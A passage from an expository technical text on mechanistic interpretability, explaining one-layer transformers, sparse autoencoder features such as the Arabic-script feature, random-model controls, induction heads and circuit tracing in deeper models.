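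This differs from what Elhage and colleagues found, partly because their correlated features were less predictable from one another. Those features became active together, but the value of one gave no information about the value of the other. In real text, relatively few shared patterns account for much of the variation, so one word is good evidence for another.

The older picture still applies when the network has more hidden dimensions. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on twelve artificial features whose correlations were circular, like those of the months of the year. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the network with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs, as in the original experiments, and with twelve it gave each feature its own direction. Both mechanisms also occurred within a single network trained on text. In one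 such network, with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU.

So correlations can produce clumps without a language model, but this doesn't show that they cause the clumps in the one-layer transformer. Prieto and colleagues describe their set-up as intentionally simple. Its features are words that researchers chose, and the network only has to reproduce them, whereas a language model learns its own features to predict text. Prieto and colleagues also have no complete theory of when one mechanism replaces the other.

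Regular shapes can also appear without correlations or superposition. Networks that learn modular addition, or clock arithmetic, arrange numbers in a circle even if every pair of numbers occurs together equally often. The circle appears because the network represents the sine and cosine of an angle and calculates with them. Accuracy fell from 100 to 94 percent when Prieto and colleagues kept only the embedding directions for those values, and to 3 percent when they removed only those directions. A circle of months and a circle of numbers can therefore look alike for different reasons, and to tell them apart researchers have to check whether neighbouring features occur together in the data.

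## The one-layer transformer: a real language model small enough to take apart

Unlike the toy autoencoder, a one-layer transformer learns from real text and has no known features to check against. But because it has only one layer, researchers can trace every path from the input tokens to the logits. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues did this for a version with an attention layer and no MLP layer, by rewriting the whole model as tables that relate tokens directly to other tokens. This method stops working when the model has an MLP layer, an obstacle that Bricken and colleagues tried to overcome in a 2023 experiment.

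### Rewriting an attention-only model as tables

Let $\mathbf{t}_i$ stand for the token at position $i$, as a vector with a one in that token's place and zeros elsewhere, and let $W_E$ and $W_U$ be the embedding and unembedding matrices. If one ignores biases, position information and a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the logits at position $i$ are

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\,\mathbf{t}_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\,\mathbf{t}_j .$$

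Here $A^h_{ij}$ is the weight that head $h$ at position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $W_{OV}^h$ combines the matrices the head uses to read from one position and write to another. The formula holds because the stream after the attention layer is the sum of the embedding and the heads' outputs, and the unembedding is linear, so it acts on each term separately.

$W_U W_E$ is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the amount that the current token adds to the logit of a possible next token. This path carries nothing from other positions, so it can learn only bigram statistics, or how often one token follows another. Each head's table $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ gives the amount that an earlier token adds to each logit if the head attends to it. Another table for each head determines where it attends:

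$$A^h_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(\mathbf{t}_i^T\, W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_E\,\mathbf{t}_j\big)$$

Each of its entries is a score for a pair of tokens, the current one and an earlier one. The softmax turns the scores at all available positions into weights that add up to one.

Each head therefore works with an earlier token, the current token, and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call these triples skip-trigrams, because other text can come between the first token and the second. For example, if "keep" appears earlier and the current token is "in", a head can raise the logit of "mind". Most heads in their one-layer models mainly copied, raising the probability of an earlier token wherever it could plausibly come next. In one model, a test based on the tables' eigenvalues suggested that 10 of the 12 heads were copying to a significant degree. Some heads could also copy a name that the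 tokenizer had split. For example, "Ralph" is usually one token when it follows a space, but it may be split into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. A head can then attend from "R" back to an earlier, unsplit "Ralph" and predict "alph".

The tables also explain some of the model's mistakes. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". One table determines how strongly "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the other determines how attending to "keep" changes the logits, so no entry depends on all three tokens.

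The rules in the tables are not quite independent, because the softmax makes tokens compete for attention. Suppose a head can attend to only two tokens, "keep" with a score of 2 and another with a score of 5. The softmax gives "keep" about 5 percent of the attention, so its effect on the logits almost disappears. A token can suppress another token's effect this way by attracting attention, which adding up separate skip-trigrams would never reproduce. With the attention weights held fixed at their values from one run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

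Whether this counts as full understanding depends on what one wants from it. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to keep in mind. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. They know how the model computes its output and what each number in it means, but they have no short summary of what it has learned.

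### Why an MLP layer stops the rewriting

One can rewrite the input to an MLP layer in the same way. If $W_{\text{up}}$ is the matrix through which neurons read from the residual stream, their values before the activation function are

$$\mathbf{a}_i = W_{\text{up}} W_E\,\mathbf{t}_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_{\text{up}} W_{OV}^h W_E\,\mathbf{t}_j ,$$

so there are tables for how much each token excites or inhibits each neuron. The output side is also linear, because the neurons write to the stream through a matrix and the unembedding is another matrix.

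The difficulty comes from the ReLU between the two. Suppose the current token contributes 1 to a neuron's input and an earlier token contributes $-2$. The sum is $-1$, so the neuron's activation is zero. Applying the ReLU to each contribution separately would give 1 and 0, which add up to 1. The current token's effect therefore depends on the rest of the input, so a fixed table entry can't describe it.

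In principle, freezing works for the MLP layer as it did for attention. If one fixes which neurons are active, the layer becomes linear and tables can describe it again. But each pattern of active neurons needs its own tables, and even 512 neurons have far too many patterns to list. The alternative is to understand the neurons one at a time. Researchers had done this in vision models, but Elhage and colleagues had little success with it in language models. They saw their limited understanding of MLP layers as a major weakness of their work, since these layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

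Bricken and colleagues said that researchers "profoundly" don't understand the one-layer model with an MLP layer. They meant that everything before and after the neuron activations has a simple form, but the activations themselves need some other description. They hoped to provide one by using a sparse autoencoder to decompose the activations into features.

### The reasons for choosing one layer

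Bricken and colleagues chose the one-layer model to test this method partly because they expected a small model to have fewer true features than a large one, so that a fairly small dictionary might include them all. Small dictionaries also train quickly, which makes it practical to run many experiments. But as they enlarged the dictionary, they kept finding more features, and rarer ones, which suggested to them that they hadn't found all the features even of this model.

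A small model also takes little compute to overtrain, meaning to train for far longer than its size would normally justify. "Towards Monosemanticity" trained its model on 100 billion tokens, although the MLP layer has only about 131,000 weights, in the hope that long training would give the model cleaner representations in superposition. The main experiment didn't test this hypothesis, since both of the transformers it compared had the same amount of training.

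The other reason was that features affect the logits almost linearly, so one can check what a feature does as well as when it is active.

### From a feature to the logits

The dictionary approximates the vector of neuron activations as $\mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$, where $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the residual stream just before the MLP layer adds its output. With row vectors, so that one reads the multiplications from left to right, the logits are approximately

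$$\Big(\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{b}\,W_{\text{down}} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i W_{\text{down}}\Big)\,\pi L\, W_{\text{unembed}} .$$

Multiplying out the bracket separates each feature's contribution. Feature $i$ adds $f_i$ times a fixed vector, whose entries Bricken and colleagues call the feature's logit weights:

$$\mathbf{d}_i\, W_{\text{down}}\, \pi\, L\, W_{\text{unembed}}$$

- $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction, a list of 512 numbers, one for each neuron.
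- $W_{\text{down}}$ is the MLP layer's output matrix. It turns the 512 numbers into a vector of the stream's width, which is 128.
- $\pi$ and $L$ stand for layer normalisation, which recentres and rescales the stream before the unembedding. $\pi$ subtracts the average of the 128 entries from each of them.
- $L$ is a diagonal matrix that approximates the rescaling.
- $W_{\text{unembed}}$ is the unembedding matrix, which gives one number for every token in the vocabulary.

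The formula is approximate only because $L$ is fixed. Layer normalisation divides the stream by its standard deviation, which depends on everything in the stream, including the feature itself. This divisor is the same for all 128 entries, so replacing it with a fixed one changes the size of a feature's effects but not their pattern across tokens.

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logit weights matter. Bricken and colleagues therefore shift each feature's weights to make their median zero. For example, if a feature has a logit weight of 0.5 for some token and an activation of 4, it adds 2 to that token's logit. This multiplies the token's odds relative to a token with weight zero by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

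Logit weights are a good check because the sparse autoencoder trains without access to $W_{\text{down}}$ or the unembedding. If a feature is active on Arabic text and also raises the logits of Arabic tokens, the autoencoder's training can't have forced this match. But logit weights can overstate a feature's importance. Its activations may be too small to matter, or it may be active only where other features already make the tokens it promotes very unlikely. Bricken and colleagues therefore also switched features off and measured the change in the model's predictions.

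### The experiment

Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers, A and B, with the same settings and data but different random starting points. Each had one attention layer and one MLP layer with 512 ReLU neurons. The data came from the Pile, a public collection of text that includes many scientific papers and a lot of computer code.

Bricken and colleagues ran each transformer on 40 million passages and kept the activations at 250 tokens from each, which gave 10 billion activation vectors. The sparse autoencoders trained on about 8 billion of these, without repeats. Taking few tokens from each of many passages kept the examples diverse, and more data made the features seem sharper and easier to interpret. During training, some autoencoder units stopped responding to anything, so they reset these units to point towards activation vectors that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

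The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the detailed analysis uses one with 4,096 features for transformer A. Of these, 168 were never active in a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 were active on less than one token in a million and behaved unusually. Excluding both groups leaves 3,636 features.

Bricken and colleagues had no single reliable measure of a dictionary's quality. They tried one based on the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, but it didn't generally agree with their own judgement of how interpretable the features were. Instead, they read examples, measured the reconstruction error, checked how many features were in use and how often each was active, and ran tests on toy models with known features.

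### The Arabic-script feature

One of the 4,096 features is active on text in Arabic script, which is also used for Persian and Urdu. Bricken and colleagues chose it for close study partly because a computer can easily recognise the script from its characters. They scored each token based on how much more likely it is in Arabic script than in the data as a whole.

Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25 percent when the feature is barely active to 98 percent when its activation is above 5. Weak activations are much less specific, but they also have less effect on the logits.

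The feature misses some Arabic text. It is often inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where another feature for Arabic script is active instead. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the feature is usually active only on the second. Even so, its activation correlated with the Arabic-script score at 0.74 over 40 million tokens.

The Arabic feature's logit weights are near zero for most tokens and high for a small group, which consists of Arabic characters and tokens that make up parts of them. To test whether the model uses the feature, Bricken and colleagues subtracted its contribution from the neuron activations and ran the rest of the model. In one short Arabic passage, this made the model worse at predicting every token in Arabic script but better at predicting a full stop, which other scripts also use. They also fixed features at high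 activations while the model generated text, and the text matched their interpretation of those features. With the Arabic feature fixed this way, the model generated Arabic script after a list of the numbers one to ten, which normally has an obvious continuation.

No neuron corresponds to this feature. Bricken and colleagues looked at the 20 passages that most activated each neuron and found Arabic in only one passage, for one neuron. The feature's direction has coefficients with a magnitude of at least 0.1 for 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a tiny part. This is consistent with the toy autoencoder, where features that rarely occur together share dimensions.

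Transformer B has a very similar feature. The two features' activations have a correlation of 0.91, but their logit weights have a correlation of only 0.23. Both features strongly raise the logits of Arabic tokens, and the low correlation comes from the small weights on all the other tokens. Bricken and colleagues attribute these small weights to interference. This is plausible because every feature's effect on the logits has to pass through the 128 dimensions of the residual stream, so a feature generally can't raise the logits of a chosen set of tokens without also changing others.

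They examined three other features in the same way. Among them, the DNA feature is active on long strings of the letters A, C, G and T, and the base64 feature is active on text that encodes binary data as letters, digits and two symbols.

| Feature | Correlation with a simple test for the context | Correlation with the closest feature in transformer B |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
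| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The low value for base64 seems to reflect a poor test more than a poor feature. For example, the test also accepts hexadecimal numbers, which have a separate feature in the model. In each case, the most similar neuron responded mostly to other things.

### How interpretable the other features are

Bricken and colleagues chose these four features because they are easy to test, so they are weak evidence about the rest. To assess typical features, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored each one out of 14 for his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the logit weights.

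Polysemantic neurons can look monosemantic at their strongest activations, so the sample covered the full range of each feature's or neuron's activity in eleven equal intervals. Jermyn scored each interval separately. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, where 0 means he couldn't suggest what the neuron represented. Features scored better at stronger activations than at weaker ones, possibly because the autoencoder finds directions at a slight angle to the ones the model uses, so weak activations partly reflect something else.

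The gap between the medians is very large, but it is based on 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, all judged by Jermyn alone. Jermyn also helped develop the method, though not knowing which items were features gave some protection against bias.

In an automated test of many more features, the language model Claude received examples of a feature's activity, wrote an explanation, and used it to predict the activity on new text. Its predictions were more accurate for features than for neurons. Claude also used the explanations to judge which tokens a feature would make more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

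None of this shows how much of the MLP layer the dictionary accounts for. To estimate that, Bricken and colleagues replaced the neuron activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much the language model's loss increased. They compared the result with the increase from setting all the activations to zero:

$$\text{share recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zeroed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

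The dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79 percent of the MLP layer's contribution, and one 32 times as large, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5 percent.

Bricken and colleagues say these percentages are probably too high as a measure of how much the features explain. A model whose MLP layer suddenly outputs nothing may do especially badly, which would make any replacement look good. In informal experiments, they reached similar percentages by training a transformer from scratch with a small MLP layer, so a high percentage can leave out much of what a larger layer does. They also expect a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would need more features than the one before. The percentages also include the contribution of every feature in the dictionary, even those nobody can interpret.

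Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model with a smoother activation function. He also found that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable. One neuron accounted well for only 4 percent of them and two to ten neurons for another 4 percent, while the other 92 percent were spread over many neurons. But more than half of his features were very rarely active and had almost the same encoder weights, and one input activated 95 percent of these rare features. Their shared direction also appeared with different random seeds, which suggested that it came from the language model, but he couldn't work out what it represented.

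### What the model learned

Many of the features represent combinations of a token and its context. In one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the" in different kinds of text, such as mathematics or physics. Bricken and colleagues had not expected this. A code would need fewer features if it had one for "the" and another for physics, like Olah's code with separate neurons for colours and shapes.

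Because features affect the logits linearly, a feature for a combination, such as "the" in physics text, can improve predictions. Separate features would add a boost for words that follow "the" to a boost for words common in physics, so a word that fits only one description would still get part of the boost. A combined feature can raise only the nouns that fit both. Attention has a limitation similar to that of separate features, which is why a head that predicts "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" also raises "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". An MLP layer can respond to combinations of several tokens and so predict more sharply.

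The sparse autoencoder could also have created some of these features. Suppose the model uses separate perpendicular directions for "the" and for physics, each with activation 1. Representing both with two dictionary features adds 2 to the sparsity penalty. A single feature halfway between the two directions can represent the same vector with an activation of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The penalty can therefore favour a combined feature even where the model has none. Bricken and colleagues thought that at least some of the combinations belong to the model, but their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Larger dictionaries also divide broad features into narrower ones, so the number of features for "the" depends on dictionary size.

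Some features interact across several steps of generated text. The base64 feature makes base64 tokens more likely, and if the model generates one, the feature becomes active again. For variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, one feature is active on the capitalised words and another on the underscores, and each makes the other's tokens more likely. These features interact only through the text, because the model has no second MLP layer to read the first one's output. In the larger dictionaries, a similar chain reproduces part of "fitness for a particular purpose", a phrase from open-source software licences that the model had probably seen very often. This resembles the memorised examples that Henighan and colleagues found in toy autoencoders.

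### Do the features describe the model or only the text?

The activations of a language model reflect the text as well as what the model does with it. A sparse autoencoder might find patterns in the text that even an untrained network would pass on. Finding similar features in two transformers doesn't rule this out. The agreement was substantial, with a median correlation of 0.72 between a feature in transformer A and the closest feature in transformer B, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But both transformers trained on the same text, so a method that only described the text would also find similar features in both.

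Bricken and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the entries within each of transformer A's weight matrices, which keeps the same numbers but destroys the arrangement learned in training. They then trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the resulting features were active on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find a sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

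Their measurements don't all support this conclusion equally well. In the automated test of activations, the shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the trained model's. Single-token features caused this, because an explanation like "active on the word 'file'" is easy to write and apply. Among the remaining features, the trained model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as well as polysemantic neurons. Human ratings also favoured the trained model, but partly because 3 of the 14 possible points are for logit weights. The shuffled model's logit weights are meaningless, so its features could score at most 11.

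Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a similar test on much larger models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used the Pythia family, public language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of the neuron activations. They compared each trained model with several random versions. In one, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything else. A third was the model before training. As a control, they ran the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared.

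For each autoencoder, a language model wrote explanations of 100 features, then used each explanation to judge whether the feature was active on highlighted tokens. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

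Random networks may score well because they preserve sparse structure already in their input. If an input vector is a sparse combination of features, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$ with most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ equal to zero, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives $W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z}$. The features now have different directions, but the same few are active, so a sparse autoencoder can still find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks with activation functions can make their inputs look sparser than they were, and they left open which effect matters more.

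Heap and colleagues write that Bricken and colleagues' automated scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers effectively. This fits the logit-weight test, where the shuffled model scored close to chance, but not the activation test, where the shuffled model had the higher median. The two studies agree more than Heap and colleagues suggest, since in both an explanation can predict a feature's activity well even if the network has learned nothing.

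One answer to the objection is that features from trained and random models differ in ways that these scores miss. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random models it tended to be lower and did not increase with depth, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues say that their results don't show that sparse autoencoders fail to find learned features. They also cite an experiment on models that play board games, where sparse autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They caution that many concepts in language are rare, while useful concepts in chess need not be, so the text itself may supply more of the structure in a language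 model.

The other answer is to look at how features affect the output. Bricken and colleagues put most weight on this evidence because the autoencoder trains without the model's output weights. When switching off the Arabic feature makes the model worse at predicting Arabic, the feature captures something the trained model uses. The comparisons by Heap and colleagues don't weaken this evidence, since a random model predicts text very badly whether or not a feature is switched off.

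Even so, the autoencoder may not have found the model's own features, only directions that are useful for describing and changing its activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by randomising parts of the autoencoder while using a trained language model. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In another, the encoder weights did, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. In a third, the directions could change, but only within a limited angle of where they started. On the large models they studied, they report interpretability scores of 0.87 for these partly random autoencoders and 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a test of whether features allow precise changes to the model's output, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained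 ones 0.72.

The version with limited movement is a weaker control than the one with completely fixed directions, because it lets directions turn until their cosine similarity with the starting direction falls to 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. A direction that began perpendicular to a real feature could reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, far more than chance would produce in a space of over two thousand dimensions. Good scores for this version may therefore reflect some learning. A test on the one-layer transformer comparable to the fixed version would be to fix the directions at random, train the encoder, and check whether the logit weights still match the contexts in which the features are active.

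## What a single layer leaves out

A one-layer transformer has few internal connections. Its attention heads read only token embeddings and positions. Its neurons read the embeddings and the heads' outputs, and only the unembedding reads the neurons. No head can therefore use another head's output, and no MLP feature can affect another feature or the prediction at a later position. In a deep model, every layer can read what any earlier layer wrote to the residual stream. GPT-3 has 96 layers, which gives 4,560 pairs of an earlier and a later layer.

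### Induction heads

If a text contains the tokens A and B in sequence and A appears again later, B is often a good guess for the next token. Elhage and colleagues found heads that make this prediction in two-layer attention-only models, and named them induction heads. The usual mechanism has three steps:

1. At every position, a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and copies its identity into the residual stream. The position of B now contains a record that A came before it.
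2. When A appears again, a head in the second layer compares it with these records, finds the match and attends to the position of B.
3. The second head copies B, which raises B's logit.

If $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ is the matrix through which the first head copies, the second head's score for position $j$ contains the term

$$\mathbf{t}_i^T\, W_E^T\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E\,\mathbf{t}_{j-1} .$$

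The matrices multiply out to a table with an entry for each pair of tokens. In an induction head, the entries are large where the two tokens are the same. The term depends on the token at $j-1$, although the head attends to position $j$. A head in a one-layer model can't use the token at $j-1$ this way, because its score for position $j$ depends only on the current token, the token at $j$ and their positions.

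Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the first head's output enters the keys, the vectors a head compares with its query. An earlier head can also change a later head's query (Q-composition) or the information the later head moves (V-composition). Through V-composition, for example, two previous-token heads in sequence can fetch the token two places back.

Induction heads can continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. The one-layer head that completes "Ralph" from "R" does something similar, but only for token pairs it learned in training.

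The first head in the circuit has almost no direct effect on the output. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a two-layer model that reached 99.99 percent accuracy on a task that requires induction. Cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output, while keeping the second layer's activations unchanged, lowered accuracy only to 99.98 percent. Earlier in training, the first-layer heads had contributed directly to the model's accuracy, perhaps through skip-trigrams.

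*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a model gains from context by comparing its loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. In models with at least two layers, the difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, in the same short period when induction heads formed. Neither change happened in the one-layer model.

One-layer models differ from deeper ones in many ways, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at every position with the key at the position before it, in a learned proportion. With this change, one-layer models learned to use context much better. Standard one-layer models therefore seem to fall short because their heads lack information about the preceding token, which a standard transformer gets only through a second attention layer.

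There is also a mathematical limit. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that if a one-layer transformer solves the task on every input of length $n$, then

$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n),$$

where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the width, $p$ the number of bits of precision, and $\Omega(n)$ means that the product grows at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer transformer needs only a constant number of heads, constant width, and precision that grows with the logarithm of $n$.

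The proof uses a game in which Alice has $k$ bits and Bob has to name one of them. Only Bob knows which one, and Alice can send him only one message, so the message must contain at least $k$ bits. Suppose they write Alice's bits into a sequence, with a question mark before the bit that Bob needs, a zero before every other bit, and another question mark at the end. A model that performs induction outputs Bob's bit. In a one-layer transformer, Alice can summarise her tokens' contribution to each head as a weighted average and a total weight. Her message's length is then proportional to $hmp$, so $hmp$ has to grow with $k$. The proof holds for any function applied after the attention layer, so adding an MLP layer doesn't help.

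The bound is loose for passages of ordinary length. A model with eight heads, a width of 128 and 16-bit numbers has an $hmp$ of 16,384, so the theorem doesn't rule out a one-layer solution for passages of a few hundred tokens. The evidence that one-layer models don't learn such a solution comes from experiments.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) reports the same kind of limit for recognising correctly nested brackets as for induction. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) presents a proof that two layers can represent induction, even when the prediction depends on several preceding tokens.

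In deeper models, induction heads can also do more than copy. Olsson and colleagues found a head in layer 7 of a 40-layer model that continues repeated random tokens and also helps translate between English, French and German. One explanation they offer is that earlier layers supply more abstract representations, which let the head match words by meaning. A head in a one-layer model can match only token embeddings.

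### Features that act through other features

Because nothing comes between the MLP layer and the logits, Bricken and colleagues could interpret every feature of the one-layer model by its effect on the output (as an "action feature") as well as by the inputs that activate it. That effect sometimes explains why a feature is active on seemingly unrelated words. For example, one feature for "the" in mathematical text is also active on words like "special" and "this". These words have little in common except that a noun phrase often follows them, and the feature makes mathematical nouns more likely.

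Deep models also have features that act mainly by activating later features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces an example in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". According to the paper, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-promoting features together activate features that promote "Austin". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this two-step path.

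Lindsey and colleagues tested the path by suppressing groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote capitals, and the model named a different state capital. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

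A feature's logit weights describe only its direct effect on the output, so they wouldn't be enough to explain the Texas features. Whether those features lead to "Austin" depends on which other features are active. In the one-layer transformer, researchers could confirm that a feature represents Arabic script by checking that it promotes Arabic tokens. To understand an intermediate feature in a deeper model, they have to follow its effects through later layers, whose features also need interpreting.

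A one-layer model could imitate the two steps if the embedding of "Dallas" already contained a direction for Texas. This wouldn't work for a city whose name takes several tokens. The model would need its only MLP layer to recognise the name, leaving none to combine the state with the question. It would have to learn each pairing of city and question separately.

Features in a deep model can also affect words much further ahead. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. The model then ended the second line with "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both features and activated one for "green", the probabilities for the final word changed only if they intervened at the line break. In a one-layer model, a feature at the line break can affect only the first token of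 the new line.

These examples were selected from the cases where the method worked. It gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems.

### Loops through generated text

Features can form chains through generated text, as in the base64 feature's loop. Bricken and colleagues compare these chains to "finite state automata", simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. Tamil script produces a loop of two features because the tokenizer usually splits a Tamil character into two tokens. One feature is active on the first half of a character and predicts a second half, and the other is active on the second half and predicts the start of another character. For HTML, four features are enough to generate a tag, a line break, some indentation and another tag.

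These loops run through the generated text, not through a circuit inside the model. During training, the model predicts the next token of real text and never has to continue its own output, so it doesn't learn features that work together in this way. The features fit together because Tamil characters and HTML tags follow regular patterns in the training data. If someone replaced a generated token, the next features would respond to the replacement and the loop could end. In the planned rhyme, by contrast, features affect later computation inside the model before the word "rabbit" appears in the text.

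Bricken and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could produce loops whose parts do adapt to one another, because the model learns from text it generated itself. They did not train their one-layer transformer this way.

### Why one layer favours linear features

Bricken and colleagues warned that a one-layer model is especially likely to have linear features, because a property can improve the model's predictions only if the unembedding, which is a linear map, can use it.

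Suppose that two neurons represent a property by having exactly one of them active. The activations $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ then mean that the property is present, while $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ mean that it is absent. No weighted sum of the two activations, with any threshold, separates these cases. But a later MLP layer could recover the property by computing

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1),$$

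which is 1 when one neuron is active and 0 when both or neither are. A deep model could therefore use a representation that would be useless to a one-layer model. It still has some reason to prefer linear features, because every later layer begins by multiplying the stream by a matrix.

The argument for concentrating on strong activations is also weaker for deeper models. In the one-layer model, doubling a feature's activation roughly doubles its effect on the logits, so the strongest activations matter most. Bricken and colleagues thought this was probably true of deeper models too, but had only informal arguments for it.

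Sparse autoencoders have found interpretable features in multilayer models, including one with six layers, so such models have at least some linear features. This doesn't show that all their features are linear, because a sparse autoencoder describes every activation vector as a sum of directions, whether or not the model represents information that way.

### A hundred features for "the"

Besides sharper predictions and the sparsity penalty, the lack of depth could also explain why there are many features for "the" in different kinds of text. In a one-layer model, the MLP layer is the last place where the model can combine "the" with the subject of the text, such as physics, before the output. A deeper model could represent the two separately at first and combine them later.

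The Dallas example fits this idea, since Texas and "capital" have separate features, which later features combine. Lindsey and colleagues also trained their features with a sparsity penalty, so the penalty doesn't always merge ideas that occur together. But one selected example can't show how common this arrangement is, and it involves a chain of facts rather than a word and its context.

Some combinations are clearly useful. Bricken and colleagues give the example of "die", which is an article in German and a verb or noun in English, so it makes sense to treat the two separately. In their smallest dictionary, they also find features that are active on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. The direct path from the embedding to the unembedding can already make any prediction that depends only on the current token, so using neurons for this would add little. In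 larger dictionaries, the "P" feature splits into many features for "P" in different contexts, each with its own effect on the logits. They conclude that the model has the narrow features and that the small dictionary merged them.

However, the model with shuffled weights also produced many single-token features. Neurons can therefore encode which token is present even when the model doesn't use that information, which makes the "P" feature weaker evidence.

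The top words in a feature's logit weights don't show whether the feature is a true combination of a token and its context or only the sum of a direction for each. A broad feature for "the" in mathematics promotes words like "denominator" and "theorem", while narrower ones promote "dataset" and "classifier" in machine learning or "quotient" and "subgroup" in algebra. If the machine learning feature were only the sum of a direction for "the" and a direction for machine learning, its logit weights would be the sum of theirs, and "dataset" would still rank near the top because both directions promote it. A better test would look at words that are common in machine learning but rarely follow "the". The sum would still promote them, while a true combination need not.

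Researchers do not know how many of the combined features come from the penalty, or how many would disappear from the same place in a deeper model.

### Following features through many layers

Features in a deep model can persist for many layers, because information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it. Sparse autoencoders that each read one layer may find the same feature repeatedly, and they don't show how one layer's features produce those of the next. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads several layers together and reconstructs all of them from one set of feature activations, so a persistent feature can appear just once. The crosscoder still doesn't describe the computation that links the layers.

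A transcoder is closer to the computation. It reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output using sparse features, which can then replace the neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. If $\mathbf{x}^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the features $\mathbf{a}^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell$ are

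$$\mathbf{a}^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, \mathbf{x}^\ell), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, \mathbf{a}^{\ell'} .$$

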